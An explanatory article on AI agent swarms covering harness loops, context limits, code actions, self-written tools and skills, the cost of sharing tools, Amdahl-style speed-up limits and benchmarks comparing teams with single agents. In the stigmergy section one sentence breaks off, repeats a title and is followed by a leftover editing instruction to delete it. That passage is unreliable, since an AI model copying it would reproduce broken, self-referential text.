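# Agent swarms that write and run their own tools: what they add to a single AI agent, and their coordination, cost and reliability problems

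## What an agent swarm is and how its parts work

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents, from a handful to several thousand, that work in parallel on one goal. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. The goal is often a software task too large for one agent to finish comfortably, such as clearing a long list of bugs or moving an old program to a newer library. Many agents act by writing and running code, which lets them make their own tools as they work. Some models also write the program that directs the other agents.

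### A single agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Companies also charge for models by the token. Anthropic's product page for one of its models, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

A model only produces text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, has to open files and run tests. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for an action, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder.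 If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no further request, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user instruction.

The prompt in this loop keeps growing, but it has to fit in the model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for most of the newer Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. At Anthropic's rate of about 500 pages to 200,000 tokens, a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Long tasks can fill even that, because every file the agent opens and every error message it triggers stays in the prompt. The model also rereads the whole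 prompt in each round, so if a hundred steps each add 2,000 tokens, the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens and the model has processed roughly ten million in total. Harnesses can reuse the computation from earlier rounds, which makes the rereading much cheaper but doesn't shorten the prompt.

A context window can also cause problems well before it is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls each token less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows. This happens partly because every token can affect every other, so the model has to track n² relationships among n tokens. Some models degrade more gradually than others, and Anthropic expected larger windows to have the same problem.

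There are a few ways to deal with a context window that is filling up. The harness can compact the conversation by having the model summarize it and then starting afresh from the summary, though the summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter later. The agent can keep notes in a file and reread them. It can also hand part of the work to another agent with an empty window, which might go through tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Using several agents can therefore get around the limits of a single window as well as save time.

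An agent that runs code can delete the wrong files or send data somewhere its owner didn't intend. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the damage, typically by restricting which folders the code can change and whether it can reach the internet. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only commands that go through Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from outside servers have to provide their own protection.

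### Shared code

Agents working on the same software normally share a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one saved set of changes in that history. A branch is a separate line of commits, where an agent can change the code without affecting the main version. Merging brings the changes on one branch into another, usually the main one. If two branches have changed the same part of a file in incompatible ways, merging them causes a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide which version to keep. On GitHub, a widely used host for repositories, a proposed merge is called a pull request, and reviewers and automatic tests have a chance to stop a bad change before it is merged.

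Git, the program that usually manages this, can give each agent a private working copy, called a worktree. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) recommends worktrees because they prevent merge conflicts while the agents work. This only postpones the conflicts until the branches are merged. *Technology Radar* (2026), a twice-yearly survey of software practice by the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that worktrees can leave behind a tangle of partly merged branches.

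OpenHands, a company that makes software for running coding agents, notes in its guide *What Is an Agentic Swarm?* that Git does not catch edits that look fine separately but break the program when combined. For example, one agent might rename a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file. Git merges both edits because no lines conflict, but the program fails.

### One agent, or a coordinator with ten workers

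One example of a small job is finding every call to an outdated function in a project of 200 files. If the files average 3,000 tokens each, the whole project is 600,000 tokens.

A sensible agent would start by writing and running a few lines of code to search every file for the function's name, rather than reading them all. It would have a list of matches within seconds. Then it would open the doubtful ones, such as a mention in a comment or a different function with the same name. In a tidy project, that would finish the job, and using nine more agents would only add expense.

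The task is harder when a text search isn't enough, perhaps because the code often refers to the function by other names. The agent then has to read most of the files. Up to 600,000 tokens accumulate in one context window, and by file 180 the agent may no longer recall something it needed from file 12.

A coordinator, the agent that splits the goal into parts and assigns each to a worker agent, might help here. Other names for the coordinator are planner, lead and orchestrator, and many tools call the workers subagents. The coordinator lists the files, divides them into ten groups of twenty and writes each worker a brief that gives the function's name, what counts as an outdated call, which files to read and what form the answer should take. The harness starts ten loops, each with its own empty context window. Each worker reads about 60,000 tokens and returns a list of file names and line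 numbers. If each list takes 1,500 tokens, the coordinator reads 15,000 tokens of results instead of 600,000 tokens of code. It confirms that the lists cover all 200 files, combines them and sends anything doubtful back to be checked again.

With ten workers, the job will take more than a tenth of the time, because the coordinator has to split it before they start and can't combine their results until the slowest one finishes. This chain of unavoidable steps is the critical path. The ten sets of instructions and the coordinator's own reading and writing also add to the total work.

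The more serious weakness is that each worker sees only its own lot. If a file in lot three gives the function a second name, and files in lot eight call it by that name, the worker on lot eight may well miss those calls. The coordinator then receives ten lists, with nothing to show that one is incomplete.

Real jobs of this kind usually involve changing the calls as well as finding them. According to AI Engineer's *Automating Large-Scale Refactors with Parallel Agents*, the write-up of a talk by Robert Brennan of OpenHands, these jobs are manageable when tasks are bounded, the dependencies between them are explicit, workspaces are separate, and there is enough checking for human reviewers to stay ahead of accumulating mistakes.

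### Where the word "swarm" comes from

The word "swarm" comes from the study of insects, and it fits most AI swarms rather badly. Theraulaz and Bonabeau write in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that biologists had long puzzled over how a colony can look well organized when each insect seems to work alone. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an answer after watching termites rebuild their nests. A particular arrangement of building material prompts a termite to add to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next action, by the same termite or another. Grassé called this stigmergy, which means coordination through changes to a shared environment, without a central planner or messages. Thirty years later Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the phrase "swarm intelligence" in work on robots.

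Stigmergy can go wrong when damage resembles a cue. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment by Smith on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, with each finished stage serving as the cue for the next. Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel that had already passed its third stage. The hole resembled the bare nest entrance that normally triggers the first stage, so the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first.

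According to OpenHands, a swarm is strictly speaking decentralized, but engineers mostly use the word for systems in which a lead agent splits a task among several workers that run in parallel. Thoughtworks' *Coding agent swarms* (2026) instead distinguishes swarms by size. It describes a swarm as dozens to hundreds of agents, with the AI itself choosing how many and what kind, and a "team" as a small, deliberately chosen group. Because the term has no settled definition, it helps to check who or what assigned the work in any reported swarm.

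A swarm of language models loses one big advantage of a natural or simulated swarm, whose members are simple and use few resources. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) showed this in *LLM-Powered Swarms* by rebuilding a classic simulation of flocking birds so that a language model, prompted separately for each of three rules, worked out every bird's movements. Thirty trials with three birds and five time steps took 1,350 prompts and about 1,054 seconds. The ordinary program took 3.5 seconds and kept the flock together better. Nobody would use a language model for this in practice, and we can learn little about coding from the experiment.

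Swarms that rely on stigmergy do exist, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is one of several works to point out that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) 

[Drafting slip: delete the unfinished sentence just above, which begins "*The Hitchhiker's Guide*". The text continues from here.]

Agents can leave traces for one another in shared documents, code repositories and task queues (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) describe how the security company Socket uses about 30 agents that start on a timer and have no coordinator. Each run reads the bug reports and pull requests on GitHub, does one bounded task and exits. Its only memory is what earlier runs left there. Merged pull requests rose from 2.2 a day to about 35, but this was not a controlled experiment, since the company added the agents over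 eleven days and kept adjusting their instructions. People still approved nearly every merge. Jiang and Lysenko also warn that old notes can mislead later runs.

### Three kinds of parallel work

"Many agents" can mean many independent attempts at one task. For example, ten agents each search all 200 files without seeing one another's work, and a person or program pools their answers or picks the best. If each agent missed 10% of the calls, and the misses were unrelated, two agents together would miss 1%. Copies of the same model probably overlook many of the same odd cases, so the gain is likely to be smaller. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) treats this pooling of independent estimates as the core of swarm intelligence, and finds that information systems research has mostly studied delegation instead.

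Delegation assigns agents to different parts of a task, as with the ten batches of twenty files. It saves time and gives each agent a fresh context window, but it provides no second opinion because only one agent reads each file.

Agents can also send each other messages. Osmani writes that in the coding tool Claude Code, subagents report only to the agent that started them, while members of an "agent team" share a task list and message each other. In one demonstration, the agent building a search function sent the agent building the search page exact instructions for calling it, without going through the lead agent. A message like that could have helped the worker on lot eight. But each message takes up space in the recipient's context window, and ten agents form 45 possible pairs. OpenHands warns that such dense connections make failures harder to observe and contain.

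Real systems mix these arrangements, and all of them have problems with coordination, cost and reliability. Coordination means keeping agents from duplicating, blocking or undoing one another's work. In the Socket swarm, a queue that screened changes before merging rejected 29 failing pull requests from agents and delayed others by a median of 26 minutes. Cost covers tokens, computing and human reviewers' time. On the one day Jiang and Lysenko sampled, the agents cost about $1,200 for 69 merges, excluding automatic tests. Reliability is whether the finished work is correct. Of 450 issues the swarm's records listed as fixed, at least 25 had incorrect fixes, and seven of those fixes reached users uncorrected.

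## Equipping agents to write and run their own tools

The harness gives an agent tools, such as those for reading files and searching the web. The agent can call these one at a time with fixed requests, or it can write and run a program that calls several of them, which is known as a code action. If the agent saves the program to use again, the program becomes a new tool that other agents in a swarm can use too.

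### Fixed requests and code actions

In *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post for the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai describe how a model makes a fixed request. The model writes a special start token, then a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs (such as the city for a weather report), then an end token. The result goes into the prompt, and if the next tool needs it, the model has to copy it into a new request.

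In a code action, the model instead writes a program in a language such as Python or JavaScript. The harness runs the program in a sandbox, where it can call one tool, pass the result directly to another, repeat this for a hundred items and discard unneeded data. Only what the program prints goes into the context window.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) includes an example in which someone asks which of the 20 people on a team overspent their travel budgets in the third quarter. The agent has one tool that lists the team, one that returns a person's expenses and one that gives the spending limit for a job level.

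With fixed requests, the agent first gets the list of 20 people. It then requests each person's expenses, and each reply contains 50 to 100 lines for flights, hotels and meals. After it looks up the limits, its context window contains up to 2,000 expense lines, and it has to add up each person's spending by reading them. If it makes the requests one at a time, it also rereads the first person's expenses about twenty times.

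With a code action, the agent writes one short script that gets the team list, looks up the limit once for each job level, fetches everyone's expenses in parallel, adds them up, and prints the names and amounts for the people who went over. Only those two or three names and amounts enter the model's context, instead of the 2,000 lines.

That is also the main drawback. Anthropic's script adds up every expense it receives for a person and compares the total with the travel limit. If the records include a new laptop, or a hotel bill in another currency, the answer will be wrong but look normal. An agent reading the lines might have noticed the problem. An agent can print a few sample lines before trusting its script, but it has to think of doing so. Anthropic advises against calling tools from code when the model should reason about all the intermediate results, and sees little benefit for a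 single simple request or a lookup with a short reply.

### Early experiments

Agents were already building up collections of their own programs in 2023. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing code. For each task, such as making a stone shovel, GPT-4 wrote a program, ran it and revised it using the error messages and what had happened in the game. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the harness saved the program to a library with a description. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds of revision, the agent moved on to another one. For each new task, the harness searched the descriptions for the five most relevant programs, and new programs could call old ones.

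Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as rival agents. To see how much the library helped, the researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. It completed all twelve attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library, it completed eleven and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all twelve attempts by itself but completed four when it had Voyager's library. This is the most relevant result for a swarm because it suggests that one agent's tools can be useful to another, although three attempts per task is very few.

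*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three worked examples of a problem, tested it on three more, and packaged it with samples showing how to call it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, then used the function on 240 new problems. On a meeting-scheduling task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18.9% when it reasoned in words and 100% with the tool, while GPT-4 reasoning in words scored 55.6%. On a logic task, the tool raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score less, from 66.4% to 79.7%, and GPT-4 scored higher than that without a tool.

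Making the tools was harder than using them. On three of the six tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to make a working tool in all five attempts, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of five attempts on each of those tasks.

The Voyager and tool-maker experiments used programs but didn't compare code directly with fixed requests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, using 17 models and 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Twelve of the models did best, or tied for best, with code. The strongest, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with requests written as text and 52.4% with requests in JSON, a standard format for structured data. With code, it also needed about two fewer rounds per task. Many of the weaker models solved almost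 nothing in any format, so their results are little help in comparing the formats.

Code may have this advantage because models have seen so much of it, and because it can express loops and conditions. Varda and Pai point out that models learn from millions of real software projects, but have seen tool requests only in examples their developers made up for training. The 2024 experiment gives some support to both explanations. In a separate test with only one tool call per problem, where loops are no help, code still did as well as the other formats or better for most models. Its lead was larger on tasks that combined tools. The models tested are very old, and developers have since trained newer ones heavily on tool requests, so the size of the gap may have changed.

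### How many tokens code saves

Much of the recent interest in code actions comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic launched in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside services. Each service describes its tools to the agent, and harnesses have usually put all the descriptions in the context window at the start. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, also from November 2025, describes two ways this wastes tokens.

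The first is the descriptions themselves. If the agent sees the tools as files in a folder, it can open only the ones it needs. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Cloudflare's own service offers over 2,500 operations. In a second Cloudflare post, *Code Mode* (February 2026), Carey estimates that describing them all as tools would take 1.17 million tokens, more than a whole context window. Cloudflare instead provides two tools, one that runs code to search the list of operations and one that runs code to carry them out. Their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. By March 2026, Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* listed code mode as the default for all portals, gateways that connect an agent to several MCP services at once.

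The second source of waste is intermediate results. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from a document store to a customer database, the model has to read the transcript and then write it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens and introduce copying errors. A program can move the text directly from one system to the other.

The savings of 98% or more come almost entirely from cutting tool descriptions, and an agent with only five tools has few to cut. The savings are also calculated against an agent that loads every description. Anthropic has a search function that finds tools by name and description, which reduces the starting load in one example from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 without any code actions. Anthropic's measurement on complex research tasks is a better guide to the savings on a whole job. Calling tools from code reduced average use on those tasks from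 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test.

Writing programs takes tokens as well. In a test by the consultancy AIMultiple (*Code execution with MCP*), the model read 78.5% fewer tokens with code execution but wrote 2.2 times as many. Companies charge more for written tokens, but the model wrote so few in this test that the total still fell by 77%.

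The operator also has to provide somewhere safe to run the code, with limits on resources and some monitoring. This matters more in a swarm, where hundreds of programs may be running at once. Varda and Pai describe sandboxes that start in a few milliseconds and use a few megabytes of memory, so every program can have a new one. The programs have no internet access and can reach outside services only through the tools they've been given. The access keys stay outside the sandbox, so the programs can't leak them.

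Some developers skip MCP entirely. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) prefers to let coding agents use ordinary command-line programs and code libraries. Carey objects that this requires a shell (the text interface for giving commands to a computer), which some environments lack and which gives an attacker far more to work with than a small sandbox does.

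A program may be able to call a tool that starts another agent. With OpenClaw's *Swarm* feature, for instance, a code action can serve as an orchestration script that launches dozens of workers and collects their results.

### Tools made during a task

Most code actions run once and are not saved. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a coding agent does better if it deliberately makes tools as it works. The agent starts with only a shell. Its instructions explain how to save a script as a tool, and after every step the harness prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help.

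Some of the resulting tools improve on standard commands. One edits a file and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. The standard shell tool, sed, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent may think it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. Another searches code, skips irrelevant folders and shows only the first 20 matches, which keeps the context window from filling up. Others are specific to one problem, such as a script that makes a library-catalog format readable. The agent couldn't have known it would need that script until it started work.

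On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with the basic shell agent and 76% with tool-making, a difference of only seven problems. It created an average of 3.3 tools per problem. On all 500 problems, its score rose from 70.6% to 75.4% with tool-making, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. GPT-5 gained 3.4 points with almost no change in cost.

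The tools may not account for all of the improvement. When the researchers told the agent about tool-making at the start but left out the reminder after each step, it made nearly as many tools, 2.9 per problem, yet solved only 64% of the 50 problems. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads to tools that suit the problem better. The reminder may also help simply by making the model stop and think.

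Weak models can do worse when allowed to write their own tools. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Cheap models used as workers would probably do better with finished tools.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem, so its results don't show whether the tools are worth keeping. More recent evidence is mixed. In *CUAWright*, an October 2026 study of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol saved its own code in about 85% of tasks. In one task, it had to find certain medical records among the files on a desktop, so it wrote a script to combine all the images into one and read them together. It saved 776 program files in total but used only 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once.

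*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares agents that can build up a set of tools with agents that have only the Bash shell, on office tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used most of the tools they made, but fewer of those tools were useful in later tasks. On tasks where agents used their own tools, they did not score detectably higher than agents with only Bash. Saved tools worked about as often as newly written code with Opus 4.8, and less often with GPT-5.5. A strong model with a shell can write a suitable script whenever it needs one, so the main reason to keep a tool may be to save tokens rather than to get better answers.

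### Whether self-written skills help

Agents can also write down advice as skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written or selected. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

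In three of the combinations, the agent first wrote skills for the task and then tried to solve it using only those. Success rates were lower than for agents with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues found three causes in the records: the agent sometimes never opened the skills it had written, writing them sometimes took effort away from the task, and the skills sometimes contained confidently stated errors.

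*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that an earlier version of the benchmark found a drop of only 1.3 points. The tasks and models have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are worse at writing skills, but the problem persists with better models.

Other tests of skills written in a single attempt have also been disappointing. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant gain on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations. In *SkillOpt* (2026), skills that a model had written in one attempt changed GPT-5.5's scores in the Codex harness by between −4.0 and +10.4 points across five benchmarks. The results in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) are more favorable, as its agents did better with their own skills than with none, though not as well as with human-written ones.

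This makes sense if a model writing a skill can draw only on what it already knows. It could have applied that knowledge directly to the task, and the skill only adds more to read. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found little benefit on investment tasks, but it raises the possibility that self-written skills would help if agents kept, tested and corrected them over time.

There is now fairly good evidence that revising skills in light of results improves them. In *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026), models repeatedly diagnosed and revised their own skills, checking for example whether the agent had followed the instructions and whether the skill was used on the right tasks. This closed 47% to 67% of the gap with human-written skills on SkillsBench. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, a library of 22 skills that drew on records of earlier attempts raised the success rate from 16% to 52%.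 In *SkillOpt*, revision raised each of GPT-5.5's five benchmark scores by more than human-written skills did, with gains of 5.0 to 57.5 points. The largest gains may partly come from learning the quirks of a particular benchmark. Revision can also make performance worse. A rival system, EvoSkill, improved four of the scores but lowered the fifth by 20.4 points.

Self-made tools have an advantage over written advice because a program that crashes gives the agent an error message to work from, while bad advice can go unnoticed for a long time. It seems reasonable for someone running a swarm to let agents save scripts that have worked, but to keep self-written instructions out of the shared folder until they have improved results on tasks other than the one that prompted them.

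### When a tool pays for itself

A tool that takes M tokens to make and saves s tokens per use produces a net saving once an agent has used it more than M/s times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool takes 30,000 tokens to write and test and saves 5,500 per use. Five uses save 27,500 tokens, which is less than the tool took to make, but the sixth brings the saving to 33,000.

Suppose fifty agents each need the tool four times. None of them reaches six uses, so each loses 8,000 tokens by writing its own. If they share one copy, they use it 200 times in total.

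| Arrangement | Tokens spent making tools | Tokens saved by using them | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, five uses | 30,000 | 27,500 | −2,500 |
| One agent, six uses | 30,000 | 33,000 | +3,000 |
| Fifty agents, fifty separate copies, four uses each | 1,500,000 | 1,100,000 | −400,000 |
| Fifty agents, one shared copy, four uses each | 30,000 | 1,100,000 | +1,070,000 |

This calculation treats all tokens alike, although written tokens cost more than read ones. Suppose the model writes 10,000 of the 30,000 tokens and reads the rest, and the tool saves only read tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the tool costs 56 cents to make and saves 4.4 cents per use. It then pays for itself on the thirteenth use instead of the sixth, which makes separate copies an even worse idea. A shared copy still saves $8.80 over 200 uses, before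 subtracting the 56 cents.

If all fifty agents start together and need the tool in the first few minutes, many of them will write their own before the first copy is ready. A coordinator can have one agent make the tool in advance, but the other 49 then have to wait, which lengthens the job's critical path.

### The price of sharing

In the illustration, sharing saves each agent 21,400 tokens, minus the tokens the agent uses to find the tool, learn to use it and recover from its faults.

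Finding the right tool is easy in a small collection. Cai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to match incoming problems to tools for six types of task. It chose correctly about 95% of the time and was about as good at recognizing when no existing tool would work. Large collections are harder. Their descriptions take up space, and *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work showing that agents with large skill libraries can fail by choosing the wrong skill. Anthropic reports that agents have confused tools with similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

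Searching for tools instead of loading them all helps with this. In Anthropic's tests with large tool collections, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. The search depends on names and descriptions, so if an agent saves a script as "helper2" with no explanation, other agents probably won't find it. Examples of correct use also help, raising accuracy from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's tests of requests with complicated settings.

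An agent also needs a reason to trust a tool it didn't write. The agent that made the tool probably tested it only on its own problem, and it may not work on others, like the functions from GPT-3.5 Turbo that handled only the examples they came from. A fault in a shared tool can spread to everything the swarm produces, whereas one in a private script harms only one agent's work. Running a shared tool is also a security risk, because it means running someone else's code. Researchers have paid little attention to this risk. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on the security of AI agents from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 3.5% dealt with code execution.

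When agents share tools, a change made for one agent can break another's script. Suppose one agent changes the shared search tool to return 50 matches instead of 20 because its task needs more. Another agent's script may be written to treat a list of exactly 20 matches as cut off and a list of any other length as complete, so it will now treat a cut-off list of 50 as complete. Nothing crashes, and neither agent has made an obvious mistake. The usual remedies in software are to save a changed tool under a new version number and to rerun the old tests after each change. Few studies have measured how well agents manage this. One attempt is EvolveTool-Bench, a benchmark from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) that gives an agent a fixed sequence of tasks and checks whether it reuses and combines its tools and whether old ones stop working.

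Agents create near-duplicate tools when they save new versions or fail to find an existing tool. If ten of the fifty agents in the illustration don't find the shared tool and write their own, the net gain falls from 1,070,000 tokens to 770,000. The extra copies then make later searches harder. Live-SWE-agent would have around 1,600 scripts after 500 problems if it kept them all, and many would be slightly different tools for editing or searching files.

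How quickly duplicates accumulate depends largely on how the system makes its tools. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a study of scientific problem-solving, agents mostly used the tools from earlier methods once or twice, because each was a long script written for one question. The study's own system made small tools for basic operations such as converting units, and agents used many of these ten to fifty times or more. The system in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) regularly consolidates its library, and it used 77% of its tools at least ten times on its test problems.

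Removing duplicates cut the library in *LAGO* (2026), which stores reusable agents rather than programs, from 123 entries to about 80, and the library had grown only to 86 after 150 more tasks. The system drew on the library for 84% of the agents that carried out its tasks, though this doesn't show that the stored agents were better than new ones would have been. Removing duplicates from a shared set of tools takes more care, because two tools that look alike may handle unusual cases differently, and any script that calls a deleted tool will stop working.

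## Deciding whether many agents will do better than one

Adding agents to a job can make it faster and sometimes improve the result. The speedup can largely be calculated, but whether the result improves depends on the task and has to be tested by experiment.

### How much faster a swarm can be

Nearly every job has parts that must happen in order, such as splitting up the 200 files and combining the workers' lists. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that such parts limit what extra processors can achieve, and the same is true of extra agents. If a fraction s of the job is strictly sequential and n agents share the rest equally, Amdahl's law gives

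speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5% of a job is sequential, ten agents are 6.9 times as fast as one, and 100 agents are 16.8 times as fast. Even a million agents could not be 20 times as fast, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

Amdahl's law assumes that the shared work divides evenly. Suppose instead that nine of the ten workers need six minutes each to read their files and the tenth needs nine. The coordinator takes one minute to split the job and two to combine the results. The critical path is then 1 + 9 + 2 = 12 minutes. One agent would need 63 minutes to read everything, so ten workers are only about five times as fast. Splitting the slow batch between two workers would cut the total to nine minutes, but adding workers to the other batches would not save any time.

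Each worker also costs the coordinator some time, since it has to write a brief and read the result. A simple formula that includes this is

T(n) = s + p/n + cn

where T is the running time as a share of the time one agent would take, s is the sequential part, p is the part that agents can share, and c is the time each agent adds. A larger swarm makes p/n smaller and cn bigger. The running time is shortest when one more agent adds as much time as it saves, which happens when p/n² = c, or n = √(p/c).

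Suppose s is 0.05, p is 0.95 and c is 0.0005. For a job that would take one agent 100 hours, each agent adds three minutes of coordination. The swarm is fastest with about 44 agents, which finish the job 10.7 times as fast as one agent would.

| Agents | Hours | Speed-up | Speed-up if coordination took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
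| 44 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 1 | 19.8 |

The job takes as long with 1,900 agents as with one. The speed-up changes little near its peak, so 20 agents achieve 87% of the best speed-up with fewer than half the agents needed to reach it. It usually makes sense to use far fewer agents than the theoretical best number.

The best number of agents also depends on which agents exchange messages. If every pair does, and each pair adds the same three minutes, the best number falls to 13 and the speed-up to about 6.2.

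These formulas treat the sequential part as a fixed share of the job, but in real work, how much agents can do at once changes as the job proceeds. In a search for a better way to train an AI model, for example, no agent can try a variation on an idea until the idea itself has been tested. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this kind of work as a graph of steps. A step becomes ready once all the steps it builds on are finished, and a coordinator starts new agents on ready steps as the swarm runs. A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers, and steps in the deepest layer take ten times as long as the first step. Chai fitted the shape of the graphs to records of two real searches, one for a recipe for training a language model and one for an image generator.

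Even with hundreds of steps to share out, the critical path seriously limits how much time extra agents can save. If the first step takes one unit of time, a chain from the first layer to the deepest takes about 94 units, and all the steps together take roughly 3,000. So however many agents there are, they couldn't finish the whole graph much more than 30 times as fast as one agent.

Chai scores each run by its coverage, the share of steps finished, and by its best score, the highest value of any finished step. In graphs the size of the language-model search, the best recipe is typically 94% of the way down, and in the deepest layer only about one variation in three improves on its parent. A swarm could therefore finish most of the shallow steps quickly, raising its coverage, and still be far from the best recipe. Coverage is the natural measure when the task is to clear a list of bugs, and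 best score is the natural measure when the task is to find one good design.

Starting several separate searches can also help. About one simulated graph in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95 on Chai's scale from 0 to 1. Six unrelated searches would have about a two in three chance of including at least one such graph, though some agent would still have to search deep enough to find the recipe. Chai believes that, under suitable conditions, simulation can roughly estimate the best structure for a swarm. That seems fair, but two searches for training recipes are a narrow basis for predicting other kinds of work.

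### Which tasks benefit from a team

A faster swarm is little use if its answers are worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the answers of a single agent with those of four kinds of team. All of them had the same tasks, tools and prompts, and the researchers tried to give them the same total budget. The teams worked as follows:

- In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and the harness joined their answers together without comparing them.
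- In a centralized team, a coordinator gave work to three workers and combined what they returned, over as many as five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, three agents discussed their answers with one another for three rounds and tried to agree.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its workers could also message each other.

The latest version of the study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which leaves 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. These are the average success rates for three of the arrangements:

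| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 52% | 44% | 51% |
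| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The average relative change from using a team was −0.3% across all teams and benchmarks. This average is a poor guide to whether a particular team will help, because the changes ranged from an 80.8% gain for centralized teams on the finance tasks to a 70% loss for independent teams on PlanCraft.

The finance questions suited a team because several agents could research different topics at once. One worker studied news about regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent searched one source after another and didn't cover enough of the material.

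In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made a diorite wall. A centralized team had one worker research the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third worker was necessary, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

Kim and colleagues also suspect that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, because coordination leaves each agent with less of the budget for using them. The evidence is weak. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the similarity of results within each benchmark. On WorkBench, the benchmark with the most tools (16), decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent.

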